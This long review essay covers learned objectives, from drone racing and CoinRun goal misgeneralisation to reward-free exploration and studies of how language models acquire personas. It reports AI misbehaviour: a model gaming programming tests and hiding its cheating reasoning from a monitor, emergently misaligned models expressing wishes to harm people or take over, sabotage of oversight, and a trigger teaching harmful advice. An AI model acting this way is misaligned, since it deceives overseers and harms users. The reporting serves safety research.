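Using a version of the progress objective, a real drone completed a small circular course in 6.56 seconds, against 6.33 for a precomputed fastest route. A designed controller can therefore use the objective too, but the result is weaker evidence that the objective is better, since conventional contouring control took only 5.84 seconds in the same trial. It also passed the gates less accurately, and the drone's onboard computer could evaluate only a quarter as many random plans as a desktop.

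Krinner and colleagues narrowed the gap by improving the hand-designed controller. They kept a path but let the drone move freely within a tunnel around it, corrected the model using real flight data, and tuned the controller automatically over 600 simulated trials. Their drone averaged 5.38 seconds on the real track with no crashes. They compared this with the 5.35 seconds and 85% success that Song and colleagues had reported for reinforcement learning. So the 2023 result does not show that reward training is inherently more robust than optimal control, although the designed controller caught up partly by learning from data. Krinner and colleagues also say that their controller took considerably more engineering.

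### A new track

Song and colleagues changed the drone's physics but trained and tested on the same track. New tracks are harder for policies trained this way. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained on a single track had a 0.0% success rate on unseen ones. The policies seemed to have memorised a route, although nobody had given them one. When the researchers added a gate on the path that one policy already flew, the drone flew through it and then crashed. Another policy passed the first gate of a new track, turned right as its training track had required, and crashed.

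Green and colleagues then trained a policy on many computer-generated tracks at once and replaced each track when the policy stopped improving on it. Success on unseen tracks rose to 69.8%. The policy was about 15% slower than specialists trained on each track, but on one well-known track it took 5.42 seconds, compared with 5.38 seconds for the controller of Krinner and colleagues.

How the researchers varied the tracks also mattered. Placing gates at random, rather than along smooth curves that a drone could fly, halved the combined score for speed and success. The researchers have not yet tested the policy on moving gates or very different tracks. Still, the specialists and the generalist had much the same reward, so the improvement came mainly from the range of tracks. This matches the experiments in which small transformers and puzzle-solving language models handled new tasks only after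 varied training.

### One learned controller for 25 systems

*Generalist AI Control* (Agyei and Sarhadi, July 2026) reports a single neural network that can control 25 different systems, including a Boeing 747's pitch, a chemical reactor and an underwater vehicle. The network learned from about 315,000 examples to imitate designed controllers, one for each system. Each controller was a linear-quadratic regulator with an added integral term, which sums past errors so that a small persistent error eventually produces a large correction.

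Under ordinary conditions the network performed about as well as its teachers, although it often took longer to settle. On a system of two masses joined by a spring, for example, it took 9.5 seconds, compared with 7.25 for its teacher. The researchers then limited the strength of the actuator, which they had not done in training. At a limit of 0.5 the designed controller swung widely before settling, and at 0.25 it became unstable, while the network kept the system on target both times. When they limited how fast the reactor's input could change, the designed controller again oscillated and the network didn't. With noisy measurements, the network tracked the target better than the designed controller on the reactor but slightly worse on the two masses, where it also used gentler commands.

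The designed controller had a known weakness, which makes it less surprising that the network that learned from it outlasted it. While an actuator is at its limit, the error persists and the integral term keeps growing, so the controller overshoots badly once the system responds. Engineers call this windup and have standard remedies for it, and model predictive control would have accounted for the limit from the start. The comparison shows that the network is more robust than a basic controller designed without regard to actuator limits, but not that it is more robust than a well-engineered one.

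The network is also limited to 25 systems, and someone has to specify which one it is controlling. Each system has one input and one output, and the paper gives no proof of stability.

### Wrong rewards and wrong goals

The tracking cost was a flawed statement of what the racing team wanted, and a system can satisfy a flawed objective very well. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, published by OpenAI in 2025, describes a reasoning model that was rewarded for passing automatic tests during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The model learned to end the program with a success signal before all the tests had run, and to make the program skip tests. It came to use these tricks on many of its tasks during training.

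OpenAI's researchers also tried penalising the model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With strong training of this kind, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention. The penalty had the same flaw as the original reward, because it measured a sign of cheating that the model could remove while still cheating.

A correct reward can still teach the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin, the intended goal, and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored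 the coin and ran to the end.

Reward exploitation and goal misgeneralisation differ in how the system scores on its training reward. The programming model scored highly while doing something its developers didn't want. The CoinRun agent scored poorly because it was pursuing something else. A better-specified reward would have helped with the programming model but not with the CoinRun agent.

During training, running right always earned the same points as reaching the coin, so the reward did not distinguish the agent's goal from the intended one. The levels already varied in layout and enemies, but this variety made the agent better at getting through them without separating the two goals. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. At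 2%, an otherwise perfect agent that ignored the coin would still have earned at least 98% of the available reward, so a very small difference in reward was enough to change what the agent learned to pursue.

The researchers also examined the agent's two parts separately: the actor, which chooses movements, and the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The same reward had taught them different goals, and neither goal was to reach the coin. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The actor moved right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

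*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, gaining points for each correct sphere and losing points for each wrong one. During training, the agent learned to follow a bot that knew the order. The researchers then substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed that one too and kept losing points, although it could see its score and could have used it to notice the mistake and explore for itself. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing useful. This loss of competence did less damage to its score than skilfully following the wrong bot, because an agent that does nothing usually ends near zero, while the follower ended well below zero.

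Goal misgeneralisation doesn't require a reward. Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt contained ten dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model tended to produce the question "What's 6?" before answering. It could do the arithmetic, but every example had included a question, so it had learned to include one. Goals and habits learned in pretraining can also carry over to a task like this.

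### Objectives that stay in force

The CoinRun agent's reward existed only during training, and afterwards nothing in the system checked whether the agent was heading for the coin. A model predictive controller optimizes an explicit objective every time it acts, so an engineer can read that objective and change it without retraining anything.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, wants AI systems in general to work this way. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a system with a world model that predicts the results of possible actions and a planner that searches for the actions that minimise a cost function. The world model would learn mainly by self-supervised prediction, while designers would permanently fix part of the cost function. LeCun has since called this objective-driven AI and argued that it would be safer than a language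 model. Developers can only train a language model to avoid bad answers, and users keep finding prompts that the training didn't cover. An objective-driven system would have to satisfy built-in constraints, or guardrails, whatever the prompt.

The proposal would address the failure in CoinRun, because a planner with an accurate world model and a penalty for missing the coin would go to the coin wherever it was. But someone still has to write the objectives correctly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the danger of getting them wrong to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got what he asked for. A household robot with a rule never to bring a knife near a person could still leave the knife on the edge of a table, within a child's reach. LeCun has compared writing guardrails to writing laws, which legislators often have to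 amend. Relying on amendments is reasonable where mistakes are small and visible, but less reassuring for a system that could do serious damage before anyone noticed the gap in its rules.

Some objectives can't be written as formulas. A formula can use a drone's position directly, but a rule about people needs a component that recognises people, which engineers would have to train. LeCun's design also includes a trained critic that estimates future costs, much as the critic in CoinRun estimated future reward. If that critic learned to predict low costs for reaching the wall instead of the coin, the planner would find effective ways to reach the wall.

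## Can an agent learn useful behaviour from its own experience with no reward for the task?

A language model learns from text that people wrote, and a robot trained by imitation learns from people's movements. Neither kind of data shows what happens after actions it doesn't include. An agent that acts can collect that information, but without a task reward, its training needs some other signal to favour one action over another.

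### Signals that replace the reward

An agent might move around a grid of rooms joined by narrow doorways. It can step in four directions or wait, and no cell is worth any points. Researchers have mostly used four kinds of signal to train such an agent.

Novelty methods train a network to predict something about each cell and reward the agent where the predictions are poor, so a new room yields high reward until it becomes predictable. Coverage methods reward the agent for spreading its visits evenly. Skill methods give the agent a random label at the start of each run and reward it for going somewhere that lets a second network infer the label, so label 3 might come to mean the north-east room. Empowerment methods reward the agent for being in positions from which it could reach many different places.

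Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, use a definition that amounts to

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(a_1,\dots,a_n;\, s_n \mid s)$$

$I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the agent's position $s_n$ after $n$ steps reveals about the actions it took from $s$. The maximum is over all ways of choosing those actions. If every move works as intended, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells within reach. In two steps, an agent in the middle of a large room can reach 13 cells, including its own, which gives 3.7 bits. At the closed end of a corridor it can reach only three, or 1.6 bits, so an agent trained on empowerment will move out of the corridor.

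Empowerment is a weaker training signal when it is measured over a long horizon. In the grid used by Schneider and colleagues, the agent could reach most cells from anywhere within 32 steps, so nearly every position scored the same. The researchers therefore added up empowerment over many horizons and gave the longer ones less weight. After this pretraining, agents with simple learning algorithms needed less data to learn to reach a chosen cell, but agents using PPO, a stronger standard algorithm, gained no clear advantage.

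All four signals are explicit objectives, even though none is a task anyone wants done, and the choice of signal influences what the agent learns. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) acknowledges this about a related method, in which the agent sets its own goals and practises those of medium difficulty. Someone must first decide what counts as a goal, such as having a certain number of each object on the grid, and this builds in a bias about which behaviours are worth learning. On unseen grid tasks, the method did better than both learning from scratch and pretraining with DIAYN, a well-known method for learning skills.

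### What the signals make an agent do

Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, compared novelty, coverage and skill methods in an environment where one-cell passages connect a central room to the rooms around it. They examined 50 runs of a trained version of each agent. Several agents had visited many regions during training, but the trained versions often stayed in one.

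One proposed explanation is that these signals keep changing. Once a room becomes predictable, a novelty signal stops rewarding the agent for visiting it, and the agent moves on. The prediction network may then partly forget the old room, so the room becomes rewarding again and the agent returns. Earlier coverage methods can produce similar cycles because the list of neglected places changes as data come in. Skill methods teach distinct behaviours, but together these may not cover the environment evenly.

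An agent that stays in one room is a poor starting point for many later tasks, because an agent must sometimes succeed at a task to learn it from rewards.

Pratticò and colleagues' own method, ROVER, instead minimises a fixed quantity. In a simple grid it is

$$\mathcal{J}(\pi) = \sum_x d_\pi(x)^2$$

where $d_\pi(x)$ is the share of its time that the agent spends in cell $x$, with earlier steps counting for more. With four cells, an even split gives 0.25, while spending 70% of the time in one cell and 10% in each of the others gives 0.52. ROVER estimates these shares with a learned model of the environment. The model has no data on unexplored places, so ROVER assigns them to an imaginary "sink" with a cost that the researchers set. In a test that kept only the most recent data, the agent without the sink swung back and forth between the first few rooms.

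ROVER covered the test mazes in fewer steps than the other methods. Its final policy could then cover them again in about a tenth of the steps. The number of pretraining steps grew roughly in proportion to the size of the maze, from 2,800 for 43 cells to 10,800 for 153, or about 70 for each possible goal.

The researchers also trained new agents only on each method's recorded data. With CQL, an algorithm designed for recorded data, only the agent trained on ROVER's data reached a goal in the last of five rooms, taking 26 steps. With another algorithm, DDPG, data from a skill method worked better for that goal. The best way to explore therefore depends partly on which algorithm will learn from the data.

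Pratticò and colleagues designed these small mazes to expose the failures that ROVER was meant to fix. The results are good evidence for their explanation of those failures, but weak evidence that the method would work for a robot in a kitchen.

### Giving the agent a task afterwards

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, found a way to turn a reward written after training into behaviour without further training or planning. The method relies on the fact that you can calculate an action's value by multiplying the number of future visits it leads to in each place by the reward there, then adding up the results.

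Suppose an agent in a hallway predicts 4 expected visits to the kitchen and 1 to the bedroom if it goes left, and 1 to the kitchen and 3 to the bedroom if it goes right, with later visits counting for less. If only kitchen visits earn reward, at 1 point each, going left is worth 4 points and going right is worth 1. If only bedroom visits earn reward, at 2 points each, going left is worth 2 points and going right is worth 6. The agent can use the same predictions for both rewards.

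The complication is that future visits depend on what the agent does next, which depends on its task. Touati and Ollivier therefore train a whole family of policies, each labelled by a list of $d$ numbers, $z$. They approximate the expected visits $M$ to a place $s'$ after action $a$ in situation $s$ as

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

The forward network $F$ describes where an action leads under policy $z$, the backward network $B$ describes $s'$ as a destination, and $\rho(s')$ is how often $s'$ occurs in the training data. To set a task, a user averages reward times $B$ over stored experience:

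$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[r(s)\,B(s)\right]$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$. To send the agent to one place while avoiding another, the user can subtract a multiple of the second place's $B$ from the first place's $B$.

If $F$ and $B$ are exact, the resulting policy is provably optimal for any reward, and small errors in them cause proportionally small losses. In tests that included mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the best version matched agents trained specifically to reach goals. After training, it could also perform tasks those agents couldn't, such as going to the nearer of two targets.

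However, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that exact networks need $d$ to be at least the number of combinations of situation and action, which is infinite for a robot whose position varies continuously. They also showed that with a smaller $d$, the predicted values can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. Touati and Ollivier had already seen a mild case of this in a four-room maze. With $d = 25$, the agent often stopped next to its goal because the short list of numbers had blurred the reward. Such an agent can be competent and still pursue only an approximation of what the user asked for.

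Training may also fail to converge, because $F$ and the policies depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by predicting visits only for the behaviour that collected the data, then improving on that behaviour once for each new reward. One round of improvement won't usually reach the best policy, but their version scored 24% higher on average across ten simulated domains.

Touati and Ollivier also state that their method "does not solve exploration". It needs data that already cover the places a later task will involve.

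### Humanoids that take a reward as a prompt

Exploration is especially hard for a humanoid, which falls over under most random commands. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) therefore combined forward-backward training with about 29 hours of recordings of human movement that had no task labels or motor commands. A second network learned to distinguish the agent's movements from the human ones, and training rewarded the agent for movements that looked human.

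A user can prompt the resulting model, Meta Motivo, with a reward formula, a pose or a motion to copy. The table compares its performance in simulation with that of specialist models, each trained for a single reward, pose or motion.

| Test | Specialists | Meta Motivo | Larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on 45 rewards | 249.7 | 151.7 | 179.9 |
| Reaching a given pose | 98% | 48% | 66% |
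| Copying a motion held out of Meta Motivo's training | 94% | 83% | 84% |

The specialists earned higher rewards, but fifty human judges found that they and Meta Motivo carried out the reward tasks about equally often. The judges considered Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83% of comparisons and the specialists' in 4%. The specialists learned only from the reward formulas, and a formula that rewards moving forward may not cover posture. Meta Motivo's training included recordings of human movement, which supplied some of what the formulas left out. The recordings also limited the model, which performed poorly on movements very different from them, such as those on the ground.

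In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They trained it in simulation, randomly varying its mass, friction and sensor noise and penalising unsafe behaviour such as pushing joints to their limits. The real robot could then copy motions, take up poses and follow rewards without retraining, and it recovered its balance after large disturbances.

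Its average reward score fell only from 221.9 to 207.3 when Li and colleagues moved it from one physics simulator to another. An idealised version, with complete information and no random variation in training or testing, scored 299.3. Part of that gap is probably performance given up for robustness, although the idealised version also had an easier test.

Neither humanoid model is strictly reward-free. Their designers specified much about how the body should move, but not which tasks it should perform.

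### Building with blocks

*BuilderBench* (2025), by Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, tests agents on making things, which is harder than moving their own bodies. It sets 51 construction tasks for a simulated robot that builds with cubes. In one version of the test, agents explore with no target and only later receive the coordinates of a structure to build.

The most successful of the four reward-free methods tested, which practises reaching situations it has rarely visited, completed both one-cube tasks and made some progress with two cubes. With three cubes, performance was negligible. The lack of a reward can't fully explain this, because agents trained with a detailed reward for each structure also stopped succeeding as the tasks got harder, with at most four cubes.

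One of the hard tasks is to build a T by placing two cubes side by side on top of a third. The cubes are 4 cm wide, so the centre of each upper cube lies exactly above the edge of the lower one, which makes the T unstable. Turning the lower cube by 45° extends its support from 2 cm to 2.8 cm on each side, so the T stands. An agent that has only practised stacking cubes squarely has little chance of discovering this.

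Ghugare and colleagues also tested agents based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which knew the target and had ready-made commands for picking up and placing cubes. The agents that kept notes between attempts solved over 90% of the easy tasks, but the best agent solved only two of the 27 hard ones. On the T, the Claude agent kept trying the obvious placement and concluded that the structure was impossible without outside support. These models predate GPT-6 Astra, which has since done well in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

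### Learning what one's own actions do

Language agents offer a cleaner test of what experience without reward can add. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with expert demonstrations of tasks such as shopping on a website. In each demonstrated situation, they had the model propose other actions, carried them out and recorded what happened. For example, entering an invalid date in a booking form might produce an error message. They trained the model with the next-token loss to predict the text that appeared after each action, then fine-tuned it on the demonstrations as usual. In a second method, the model compared the outcomes and wrote an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and was then trained on the explanation together with that action.

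The table shows success rates for Llama 3.1 8B in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text.

| Training | Familiar test | Unfamiliar test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 80.5% | 63.3% | 17.2 points |
| Predicting consequences, then demonstrations | 85.9% | 78.1% | 7.8 points |
| Demonstrations with explanations | 85.2% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |

Learning to predict consequences helped more on the unfamiliar test and cut the drop by more than half. This was the largest gain among the nine combinations of model and unfamiliar test. In the other eight, predicting consequences added between 0.9 and 6.2 points.

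The compared models had the same starting point, demonstrations and number of training steps, and none received a reward. The improvement must therefore come from training on the results of actions, which fits the theorems linking general competence to a model of the environment. The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the agent's own actions from that of the expert's, because the prediction stage included the results of both. But performance generally rose as the researchers added more of the agent's own alternative actions for each situation, which suggests that these mattered.

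Seeing the real outcomes also mattered. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, its success rate on the familiar test fell to 74.2%.

The experiment shows that an agent can become more robust without a reward, but not that it can do so without a task specification, because the demonstrations still specified the task. Experience reduced the number of demonstrations needed. On a shopping test, agents with early experience and an eighth of the demonstrations outperformed agents that imitated the full set. Reward was still useful. When Zhang and colleagues added reinforcement learning in three environments, the agents with early experience still outperformed those that had only imitated.

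## What goals and character does a model acquire when none is specified?

An agent rewarded for novelty has something to pursue, even if nobody has set it a task. It is less obvious that a language model does, since pretraining only teaches it to predict text. Yet chatbots built from such models refuse some requests, choose some tasks over others and occasionally deceive people. Researchers disagree about whether a predictor can have goals and, if it can, where they come from.

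### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a text predictor has no goal (*Richard Sutton*, 2025). He argued that a goal has to concern the outside world, and predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. A language model in conversation gets no such signal, so in Sutton's view it has no standard for ranking one reply above another. He also denies that pretraining supplies useful prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and the model has nothing to check its guesses against.

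Patel replied that pretraining lets a model get some answers right, which gives reward training something to build on. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He considers mathematics a special case because a system has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world by acting.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose agents that would learn mostly from long streams of their own experience and be rewarded for measured results. A health assistant might be rewarded when its user's resting heart rate and sleep improve. Today, an expert might instead rate the advice without seeing its results. Such an expert can't reward a strategy that is better than the expert realises. Agents that imitate people also copy the errors of those people's time. An agent trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained physical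 events in theistic terms, and only experiments could have corrected it.

This agent would still need a task specification. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could ask for something broad, such as better fitness, and a network would turn the request into a reward based on signals like heart rate and step count. The network would later adjust its choice of signals based on how satisfied the user was. That could fix a badly chosen reward if the user noticed the problem, but it wouldn't rule out goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even when the reward is correct.

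In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning should work together. His main complaint is that a language model's weights never change while people use it.

His description of the training objective is correct, but the model learned to predict text written by people who had goals, and it may have picked up some of those goals.

### Learning to enact characters

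"Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, describes a language model as a simulator of whatever produces text. The characters it simulates can have goals even if the simulator has none. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this idea to chatbots.

Their account starts with pretraining. Suppose that in a story, Linda has asked David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. To predict what David does next, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. Over billions of documents, it learns to do this for many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional heroes and villains, and AI systems in news and fiction.

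Developers then give the model a transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", and the model predicts the Assistant's lines. Post-training refines the model's picture of this character. Marks and colleagues view each training example as evidence about what sort of character would give that reply to that request. Users of the finished product mostly interact with the Assistant, whose traits should help predict how it will behave in situations that training didn't cover.

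Some of the evidence comes from odd behaviour. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers made Claude Opus 4 begin its reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, it went on to say that the goal was making paperclips. This goal often features in stories about AI takeover, and it is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded it. Another model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

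A model trained on human writing might say "our ancestors" for many reasons, so its internal activity is more useful evidence than its wording. Researchers have found a pattern of activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same pattern exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to find than features learned later, which would make their account look better supported than it is.

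### Changing what a model reads about AI

If the Assistant's traits come from characters in the training text, changing the text should change the Assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different writing about AI. They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misalignment rate is how often the model picks the action its developers would not want.

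For each of 2,671 questions, the researchers had other models write thousands of documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faced a similar choice. These documents made up about 1% of the training data. The researchers used the other 1,503 questions, which had no such documents, to test whether the effect spread.

| Writing about AI in the training data | Misalignment, questions with matching documents | Misalignment, other questions |
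|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so 45% is weak evidence that ordinary web text had given the model a bad character. The 9% and 6% rates are much more informative, particularly the 6%, because the model had read no documents written for those questions. Adding good examples also worked better than removing discussion of AI.

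All the models then had the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text had a misalignment rate of 34%, while the one trained on text about well-behaved AI stayed at 9%. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, so a model doesn't simply copy the behaviour its training text describes most. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away once a model has learned to represent it.

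The good examples worked almost as well when the researchers added them late. In a separate comparison of post-trained models, misalignment was 13.2% when these documents appeared throughout pretraining and 15.2% when they appeared only in the last 1% of base-model training. Developers could therefore apply the method to an existing model. The method lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

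These results come from small models answering short multiple-choice questions, and an agent may behave differently over a long task. The researchers trained each version only once. They also found that the good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment, described below.

### A persona from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a larger benefit from starting early. They added short first-person comments to about 10% of the pretraining documents. Another model wrote the comments, judging each passage by a written set of values. They wanted to give the model being trained one well-defined persona that post-training could connect to the Assistant. They compared 3-billion-parameter models trained on the comments throughout pretraining, only at the end, or never. All the models had the same post-training.

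The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas unlike anything the training had targeted. In one, an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them. Models trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than models trained on them only at the end, and about 18 points less often than models never trained on them. At a smaller scale, with 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth of the data, the differences were about 4 and 2 points. However, training on the comments only at the end was enough to help models resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training.

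Tice and colleagues found much less benefit from starting early. One possible reason is that their documents described choices much like those in the test. A model may be able to learn such choices late in training, whereas the drug-trial dilemma requires applying general values to an unfamiliar case. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also used different kinds of text and different tests.

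The early persona helped with the dilemmas only if the post-training examples expressed the same character. When they did, some values carried over directly from pretraining. When the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the written values, models trained on the comments from the start still cited that article, at 21% of their usual rate on average, while ordinary models never did.

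Further training weakened the acquired character. After training on 60,000 chemistry examples, every model did worse on the dilemmas, and the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples prevented most of the damage. Even without those examples, models with the early persona still did better on the dilemmas than the other models, so their values lasted better, but they were no less likely to comply with harmful requests.

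### Insecure code and general malice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues say that models trained this way express desires to harm people or take over the world.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers had a similar effect, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona. Because a reward is a single number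 and contains far less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues suspect that the model already represented such a character and the reward only had to activate it.

The persona account explains why bad code would lead to general malice. If training examples count as evidence about the Assistant, the odds that it is malicious rather than careful change as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid D)}{P(\text{careful}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{careful})}\prod_i\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{malicious})}{P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{careful})}$$

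Here $D$ is the set of training examples, and $y_i$ is the reply to request $x_i$. As an invented example, suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious rather than careful start at 1 to 99, and that a malicious programmer is five times as likely as a careful one to give an insecure answer that nobody asked for. The chance that the Assistant is malicious rises to 56% after three such answers and 97% after five. A malicious character would also give malicious answers about money or politics.

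Now suppose that each request asks for insecure code, as a teacher preparing a security lesson might. A careful programmer would supply it too, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 99. Experiments agree: Marks and colleagues report that models trained on the same insecure code do not become broadly misaligned if the requests explicitly ask for it. This is some of the best evidence for the persona account, because an explanation based on the code alone would predict the same result in both cases. (Real training is not this tidy, and Marks and colleagues think that treating all fine-tuning as an update of this kind is too strong.)

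Wang and colleagues also used a tool that splits GPT-4o's internal activity into about two million features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in four open models to web pages about villains and domination.

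The same experiments suggest that acquired character is not robust. The models could still answer questions fluently, but narrow training had changed the goals they pursued on subjects the training didn't cover. Repair was just as easy, with about 120 examples of secure code reducing misalignment to 0.1% and a similar amount of correct health advice reducing it to 0.5%. This helps a developer who notices the problem, but a character that a hundred or so examples can restore is probably not hard to displace again.

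Ordinary errors in a dataset may not be enough to make a model generally malicious. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Cheating on real programming tasks did not make a model generally malicious either, though it increased deception and sabotage of oversight.

A much smaller share of bad examples can teach a narrower habit. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, someone insults the adviser, who responds with subtly harmful advice. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it and in none in which the user stayed polite, so testing it only with polite users would have missed the change.

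In another experiment, researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which helpful people had one verbal quirk and dismissive people had another. The Assistant used the helpful people's quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive people's about 10%. When they instructed it to act dismissively, it switched to the dismissive people's quirk.

*Story Imprinting* suggests that its results may conflict with the persona selection model, since all the characters in its stories were human and none was the Assistant. Strictly speaking, a story about how Alex reacts to an insult is not evidence of how an AI assistant would react. The results make more sense if the language model links traits to kinds of character, so that training on one helpful character changes its representation of others. This would extend the persona selection model, but it would also make the language model's character harder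 to control, because developers would have to consider every Assistant-like person in the data.

### Is there an agent behind the persona?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of a chatbot's goals belong to the Assistant character. The underlying model might be like an operating system, which runs the character but has no goals of its own. At the other extreme, it might have alien goals and play the Assistant only while that serves them. Or post-training might have produced a simple mechanism that picks whichever character scores best. If developers trained a chatbot to hold people's attention, such a mechanism could switch between characters until one kept the user talking, even if none of the characters had that aim.

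One of their experiments shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own replies. They wrote a user message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability problem if a coin came up heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. When the model had to continue the user's message with the result of the toss, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The experiment doesn't show whether the underlying model has acquired preferences of its own or the Assistant's traits have leaked into other text.

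Even a faithful imitation of people could be dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that a very capable system with ordinary human self-preservation or moral flaws would be a serious threat. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. Sutton regards the lack of a goal as the main defect of text predictors, whereas Bengio and colleagues want a predictor that reliably lacks one. The persona experiments suggest that ordinary pretraining on human text won't produce such a predictor.

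### Could heavy reward training replace the persona?

Systems that started from random parameters and learned only from reward have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. They had no human characters to imitate, so reward training can create goal-directed behaviour by itself. With enough reward training, a language model's persona might become a thin layer over goals learned from reward, or disappear.

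Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse personas as long as doing so is an easy way to earn the reward. A helpful, knowledgeable character suits most conversations, but may be less useful to a system that runs hundreds of factories from sensor readings. Their impression, which they did not measure, was that their account had not become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Minder and colleagues point out that some laboratories now use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

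Existing experiments mostly suggest that reward training reshapes the characters a model has already learned rather than replacing them. It tends to change a model less than training on examples does, and rewarding o3-mini for wrong answers seems to have activated characters it had already learned. But those runs were small compared with the training of a leading model, and they rewarded behaviour that a human-like character might show anyway.

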